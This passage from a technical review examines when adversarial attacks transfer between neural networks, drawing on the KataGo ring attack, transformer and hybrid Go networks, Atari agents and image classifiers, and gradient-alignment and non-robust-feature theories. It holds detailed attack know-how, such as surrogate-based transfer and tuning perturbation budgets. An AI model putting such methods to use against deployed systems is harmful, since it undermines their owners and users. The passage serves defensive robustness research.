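KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a network trained this way, even when KataGo used only 32 visits per move. After more training against the improved networks, the attacker won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Only the first result shows how well the old attack transferred, because the researchers rebuilt the attack before the second.

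*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* shows the same pattern over nine rounds of training. In each round, the researchers trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the improved KataGo. They also played the attackers against KataGo networks from other rounds. Attackers could usually beat networks from earlier rounds, but they usually lost to networks from later rounds that used at least 16 visits.

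The last attacker won 42% of games against the last network at 65,536 visits. All the attackers used some form of ring, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find these versions about equally easy to handle, but each new one could beat a KataGo network that had learned to stop the others.

### A transformer in place of a convolutional network

KataGo, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero all use convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, so KataGo's developer suggested that this design might be responsible. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* tested the idea with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained it from scratch on games against itself, without any games by convolutional programs.

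The original attacker, trained on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits per move. It won a similar 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but the transformer was a weaker opponent. The researchers estimate that the transformer needs 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best human players. A further version of the attacker, trained against the transformer, won 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

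The 2.5% is a transfer rate, unlike the 78%. Together they show that changing the architecture makes an old attack fail most of the time but doesn't remove the weakness. The transformer misjudged rings even on 11 × 11 boards, so the distance across a full-sized board can't be the only cause.

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks did better against the original attacker than a fully convolutional one. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two ten-block networks on the same million human games. One was fully convolutional, and the other used transformers for three of its ten blocks. They took openings that already contained a ring from 24 of the attacker's games against KataGo, and had the attacker play each network 30 times from each opening. The attacker won 70.4% of the 720 games against the convolutional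 network and 23.9% of the 720 against the mixed one.

These rates are far higher than 2.5% or 6.1% partly because the attacker started with the ring in place, whereas against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the pure transformer it first had to get its opponent to form one. The networks in this experiment were also much smaller than KataGo's strongest, and may have lost some games simply because they played badly.

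The comparison between the two networks is more informative, since they had the same training data and faced the same openings. Ju and colleagues also had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to 1. For the ring positions, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one, out of a maximum of 4. The mixed network evidently recognised more of the doomed rings. It was also the stronger player, winning 60.9% of games against a set of KataGo networks while the convolutional network won 53.6%, but that gap looks too small to explain a threefold drop in losses.

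Ju and colleagues didn't retrain the attacker against the mixed network, so the 23.9% measures resistance to one fixed attack. KataGo's own defences also held up well against the original attacker but then failed against a retrained one.

### Trying one program's bad positions on another

A Go position with harmless added stones is closer to an adversarial image than a whole strategy is. Lan and colleagues found such positions for KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI, but they searched against each program separately. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often a position that fools one program also fools another.

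Measuring transfer would take little extra work. A researcher would collect the positions that fool each program's network and run the other three networks on them, which gives 12 pairings of source and target. The examiner has already checked that the added stones are harmless. An attack would count as transferring if the second network chose a good move before the stones were added and a losing move afterwards. Testing each position would therefore take two runs of that network and an examiner's search for any new moves it picks.

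Even a low transfer rate would be significant. In the strict two-stone attack on Leela Zero's policy, roughly one in every 39,000 positions tried was a success. If only 1% of the positions that fool KataGo also fooled Leela Zero, their success rate would be about 390 times that of the search.

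## Why transfer between networks is uneven

An attack computed using one game-playing network may ruin another network's play or barely affect it, and transfer in the opposite direction can give a different result. Most proposed explanations come from research on image classifiers. Experiments on games can test some of their predictions about when attacks should transfer.

### Fragile features in common

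Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that image classifiers rely on patterns that really do help to identify objects but that a tiny change can reverse. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes with labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the most harmful allowed change $\delta$:

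$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \text{robust: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature helps a network predict the correct output, but a small adversarial change to the input can make it misleading. Ordinary training does not filter out such features, because they reduce the loss as well as any other useful feature.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each picture in a training set until an ordinary classifier mislabelled it, then gave the picture that wrong label. For example, a dog that the classifier now labelled a cat was relabelled "cat". Every label looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained on these pictures still classified unaltered photographs well. Only the perturbations connected the pictures to their labels, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also occur in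 real cats. Two networks trained on similar data will probably both learn such patterns, and an attack that disturbs the patterns will then fool both. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some adversarial examples have other causes.

If this is also true of games, transfer should weaken as two agents' experience diverges. In the Atari experiments, FGSM perturbations transferred better between policies trained with the same algorithm than between policies trained with different ones, which is broadly consistent with that prediction. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, give a reason why the algorithm might matter. They found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness when a network learns without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture, and concluded that such features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

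Transfer from one Atari game to another is harder to explain, because the games look different. Korkmaz argues that the games share non-robust features, and cites how the perturbed agents' actions changed. In Bank Heist, 38% of the changed actions became the same action, and in RoadRunner 28% became one of two actions that steer left. This would happen if the perturbation imitated a cue for those actions, but it would also happen in a simple linear policy that multiplies the input by one set of weights per action. Adding one action's weights to every frame always raises that action's score, whether or not the weights reflect anything in the game. The agents also had similar networks, which could make them sensitive to similar perturbations even if the games shared no features.

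Results from agents trained to resist attack make the explanation less certain. Korkmaz concluded in 2022 that these agents share sensitive directions with ordinary agents, because perturbations transferred from one to the other. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mapped where the fragile features are in the picture and found that robust training had moved them. Both findings can be true if some overlap remains, but a total collapse in Pong is surprising if most of the fragile features had moved.

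### The first-order formula

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, offer an explanation that makes numerical predictions. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at an input $x$, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's loss $\ell_t$ at the same input. The attacker computes a perturbation $\delta$ from $g_s$ and adds it to the target's input. If the target's loss is roughly linear over such a short distance, it rises by

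$$\ell_t(x+\delta) - \ell_t(x) \approx \delta \cdot g_t .$$

With an $L_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, the best perturbation for the surrogate is $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s / \lVert g_s \rVert$. Substituting this gives

$$\Delta \ell_t \approx \varepsilon \,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s \rVert} = \varepsilon \,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker uses $g_t$ itself, so the cosine is 1. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the white-box effect that a transferred attack keeps.

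An attack can transfer even when the surrogate's gradient has a low cosine with the target's. In the 28,224 dimensions of an Atari input, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/168 with any given gradient, so a surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 produces perturbations about 17 times as effective as random noise of the same length. Making the perturbation ten times as large would compensate for the poor alignment, as long as the loss stays linear. White-box FGSM often works on Atari agents at ε = 0.001, so a black-box attack with this surrogate might need only ε = 0.01. This would explain why Huang and colleagues' black-box attacks did more damage at larger ε.

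Demontis and colleagues confirmed the role of gradient alignment in transfer with experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. In the digit experiment, the surrogate and the target were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images, so the alignment didn't depend on shared training examples. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) uses the same cosine measure to compare classifiers and reports that robust ones have gradients near zero at many pixels. FGSM changes every pixel by the same magnitude, so much of its perturbation has little effect on such a target.

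In their Atari experiments, Huang et al. and Korkmaz measured lost return, not the angle between the agents' gradients. Anyone with the trained agents could test this explanation with little compute, because finding the cosine of that angle for two agents takes only one gradient from each per frame.

### Why the direction matters

The cosine is the same whichever network is the surrogate, but the length of $g_t$ and the margin (the rise in loss needed to change the target's choice of move) depend on which network is the target. Suppose networks A and B both take two inputs, and the attacker has an $L_2$ budget of 0.1.

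| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | (6, 8) | (2, 0) |
| Length of the gradient | 10 | 2 |
| Rise in loss needed to change the move | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Rise caused by the attack made on A | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Rise caused by the attack made on B | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The attack made on A changes the inputs by (0.06, 0.08). B's loss does not depend on the second input, so it rises by only 2 × 0.06 = 0.12, which is too little to change B's move. The attack made on B changes the first input by 0.1, which raises A's loss by 6 × 0.1 = 0.6, enough to change A's move. Each attack works on the network it was made on, but only the one made on B transfers. An attack transfers only when the cosine between the two networks' gradients is above the target's margin divided by $\varepsilon \lVert g_t \rVert$. The cosine here is 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5 for A but below the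 threshold of 0.75 for B.

FGSM can also make transfer asymmetric because it uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. Suppose the two networks' loss gradients are (5, 1) and (1, −2). FGSM on the first network raises both inputs, which changes the second network's loss by ε(1 − 2) = −ε, making its original choice more secure. FGSM on the second network raises the first input and lowers the second, which raises the first network's loss by ε(5 − 1) = 4ε.

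Differences like these may explain why attacks on the one-legged robot transferred much better from one of its two controllers to the other than the reverse. The more vulnerable controller may have had a smaller margin along the directions in which the attacks changed its input.

### Attacks that fit the surrogate too closely

PGD usually lowers accuracy more than FGSM on the network it attacks, but its perturbations may transfer less well. Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked the image classifier VGG16 and tested the altered images on another classifier, AlexNet, in *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*. VGG16's accuracy fell from 98% to about 18% under FGSM and 1% under PGD. AlexNet's fell from 90% to about 77% under FGSM but only to 83% under PGD.

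The usual explanation is that the attack overfits to the surrogate. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (Niu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compares the surrogate to training data and the unseen targets to test data. PGD may climb to a narrow peak in the surrogate's loss. Another network's loss has a slightly different shape, so the same input may miss the peak there. An input in a broad region of high loss is more likely to have high loss in both networks. To find such regions, Niu and colleagues average the gradients at several nearby points before each step.

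Demontis and colleagues similarly argue that if retraining a surrogate on a new sample of the same data changes its loss a lot, an attack that works on one version may fail on the next. Simpler models vary less, so they typically make better surrogates. They also tend to have smaller gradients, which makes them harder to attack. Transfer should therefore work better from a simple model to a complex one of the same type than in the other direction.

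An attack that stops as soon as it fools the surrogate, as Carlini–Wagner normally does, may produce a perturbation slightly too small to change the target's output. But this can't explain why Carlini–Wagner directions transferred so poorly between Atari games, because Korkmaz scaled all the perturbations to a fixed length.

### Learning from reward

The largest asymmetry linked to training comes from image classifiers that Zou and colleagues trained by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning. The network is given a picture and picks a label at random, half the time according to its own probabilities and half the time with equal probability for every label, to encourage exploration. It receives a reward of 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one. The comparison network has the same layers but was trained on correct labels in the ordinary way. The table gives their accuracy on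 CIFAR10.

| Images shown to the network | Ordinary training | Policy-gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| PGD on the network itself | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| AutoAttack's adaptive version of PGD | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, which needs no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| PGD examples made on the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD examples made on the policy-gradient network | 48.5% | 48.8% |

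AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that adapt as they run, and against it the policy-gradient network's advantage shrinks from 51 percentage points to about one. (The ordinary network does better under AutoAttack than under plain PGD, so the two tests must have used different budgets. Only comparisons within a row are safe.)

Zou and colleagues trace PGD's failure to unstable gradients. On the ordinary network, the gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the steps mostly added up. On the policy-gradient network, it fell to about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. PGD took 250 steps of length 0.3, and the limit on the total change was 7. Steps in a constant direction would reach that limit after 24. If the directions were unrelated, all 250 steps would typically move the image only 0.3 × √250, or about 4.7. The policy-gradient network's gradients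 during the attack were also about a sixth as long as the ordinary network's, so the loss rose less for the same distance.

Transfer looks strong in one direction and weak in the other in the last two rows of the table because the examples differed in strength. The examples made on the ordinary network were strong and fooled both networks almost equally. Those made on the policy-gradient network were weak, and fooled that network no more often than they fooled the ordinary one. The policy-gradient network still had weak points, but PGD had trouble finding them when it was run on that network.

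Atari agents trained by policy gradient don't show the same resistance. FGSM removed about 90% of the return of the A3C, TRPO and PPO agents that He and colleagues tested in Breakout. Those agents learned from long games in which rewards depended on many actions, so a result from one-step classification may not apply to them.

Zou and colleagues' result is unlikely to apply to AlphaZero-style policies, so it gives little reason to expect PGD to fail on chess and Go networks. These policies learn by cross-entropy to match the results of a search, and each training position has fixed target probabilities, much as an image has a label. The Leela network studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) learned this way from searches by an earlier network. It is also a transformer, while Zou and colleagues tested only convolutional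 networks.

Training a network to resist attack also changes which targets it is useful against as a surrogate. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) used ordinary and robust image classifiers as surrogates to create attacks, then tested the attacks on both kinds of classifier. The success rates below are for GHOST, an attack that varies the surrogate slightly at each step.

| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Highly robust target |
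|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 49.4% | 0.5% |
| Robust | 18.0% | 8.2% |

Transfer worked best when the surrogate and target networks matched. Averaged across all the attacks, ordinary surrogates beat robust ones by 35 percentage points against the ordinary target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) instead concludes that perturbations from robust surrogates work on a wide range of targets because they disturb more general features. The degree of robustness may explain the disagreement, since a strongly defended surrogate may no longer respond to the fragile features that an ordinary target uses.

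### Different architectures and inputs

Attacks transfer easily between closely related image classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between smaller and larger versions of the same design, for both convolutional networks and transformers. Perturbations made on ordinary networks transferred less well to other designs, because they targeted details specific to the surrogate.

If architecture mattered as much in Go, the ring attack should have transferred better from KataGo to other convolutional programs than to a transformer. It won only a few percent of games against either kind, and the difference is too small to tell whether architecture mattered. But Ju and colleagues' mixed network lost far fewer ring positions than the convolutional one. Both results concern strategies that use legal moves, so neither shows whether small input changes would transfer.

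Small input changes face a more basic obstacle in board games than in Atari, where agents that play the same game usually receive the same frames, so a perturbation made for one can be applied to another. The perturbation may work even against a model that processes the picture very differently. Hsain and colleagues also tested a linear classifier that sees only a summary of the directions of edges in the picture, and FGSM examples made using VGG16 cut its accuracy from 42% to 27%.

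Two programs that play the same game, whether chess or Go, can convert the same board into different inputs. KataGo's inputs include planes for liberties, so an attack that adds 0.01 to one of those planes has no equivalent in a network that receives only the stones. Similarly, a transformer that reads chess positions as text has no way to receive a knight whose value has been changed from 1 to 0.99. If a perturbation doesn't correspond to a real board, an attacker can copy only the part that affects planes common to both programs. The cosine between two networks' gradients is also undefined when their inputs differ.

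Move history creates a similar mismatch. Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's output usually depended little on the earlier boards in its input, but in some positions it depended on them heavily, for reasons they couldn't identify. A copy they fine-tuned to play without the history was as strong as the original. An attack that changes only the history might fool the original but can't be made on the copy. Comparing the two networks would show how much an attack depends on history, with almost everything else held constant.

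Legal positions avoid these problems because each program converts them to its own input format, so a researcher can test the same harmless change on any two programs.

### Playing strength and memorised moves

A strong network may react to details that a weak one misses. Jenner and colleagues used this difference to find board changes for their study of how Leela plans ahead. They started with puzzles that Leela solved and a much weaker network didn't, then searched for changes as follows:

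1. Add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move another piece to an empty square. This gives a few hundred legal positions per puzzle.
2. Keep the changes that reduce Leela's probability for its original move from at least 50% to below 10%.
3. Discard those that lower the weak network's log-odds for that move by more than 0.2. A fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 10% to about 8.3%.
4. Discard those that make the position much better for the player to move, since they often just create an easier win.
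5. Choose the change that alters the weak network's move probabilities least.

Almost every puzzle had a suitable change. The changes were meant to make the original move bad, so the altered puzzles are not adversarial examples. Leela is usually right to switch moves, and the weak network is wrong to keep the original one. The procedure also selects for disagreement between the two networks, so it can't provide a transfer rate.

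The comparison between Leela and the weak network shows that a network can be unaffected by a change because it plays too badly to detect it. A harmless change that misleads a strong network could fail on a weak one for the same reason. Strength may not be the only cause of the difference, since Leela is a transformer with 109 million parameters and the weak network is convolutional with 390,000.

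In Go, the ring attack may have low success rates against other programs because they play different moves before the ring is complete, even if they misjudge the finished ring as badly as KataGo does. A program that evaluates its position as easily winning often rates several moves about equally, and its choice among them is partly arbitrary. The attacker learned which of these moves KataGo prefers. It sometimes plays moves that would let KataGo escape, because KataGo rarely does, and another program may escape without detecting the threat.

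Small differences of this kind compound over a game. Suppose the attack depends on 30 of the opponent's replies, and another program plays a suitable reply 90% of the time each time. The whole sequence then works in 0.9³⁰ of games, or about 4%, even if both programs misjudge the ring equally.

### Rates that exaggerate transfer

Some differences between published success rates come from how the attacks were tested. Attacks look much stronger against undefended networks. Djilani and colleagues found that LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks on image classifiers, succeeded 87.4% of the time against an ordinary network and 2.2% against one with a defence from 2020. They list ten theories of transfer and note that researchers tested many of them with large budgets or on undefended networks. Behzadan and Munir's 70% for Pong also comes from undefended agents, and it has no comparison with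 random noise. If noise of the same size had changed the second network's action in half the states, transfer would account for only 20 of the 70 percentage points.

Hsain and colleagues tested all their classifiers on training images, which can also make an attack look more harmful than it is. AlexNet scored 83% on the images altered by PGD and 84% on unaltered images it had never seen, so PGD may have done little more than stop it from recognising pictures it had memorised. One of their edge-based classifiers, a kernel support vector machine, scored 74% on its training images, 33% on unseen ones and 31% under FGSM. The linear classifier is better evidence of transfer, because it scored about the same on seen and unseen images before the attack lowered its accuracy.

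A poorly fitted surrogate can make transfer look asymmetric when it isn't. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) compared a conventional neural network with a quantum classifier, and attacks seemed to do more damage in one direction than the other, although the perturbations were about equally well aligned with the target's gradient in both directions (cosines of 0.40 and 0.36). The researchers at first took this as evidence against the alignment theory, but later found that the surrogate's poor fit had produced the apparent asymmetry. The same problem could affect game-playing surrogates trained by imitation. When Behzadan and Hsu's surrogate had seen only 1,000 steps of a DQN agent's play, almost none of its attacks worked on that agent, which may reflect the surrogate's poor fit more than the agent's resistance to attack.
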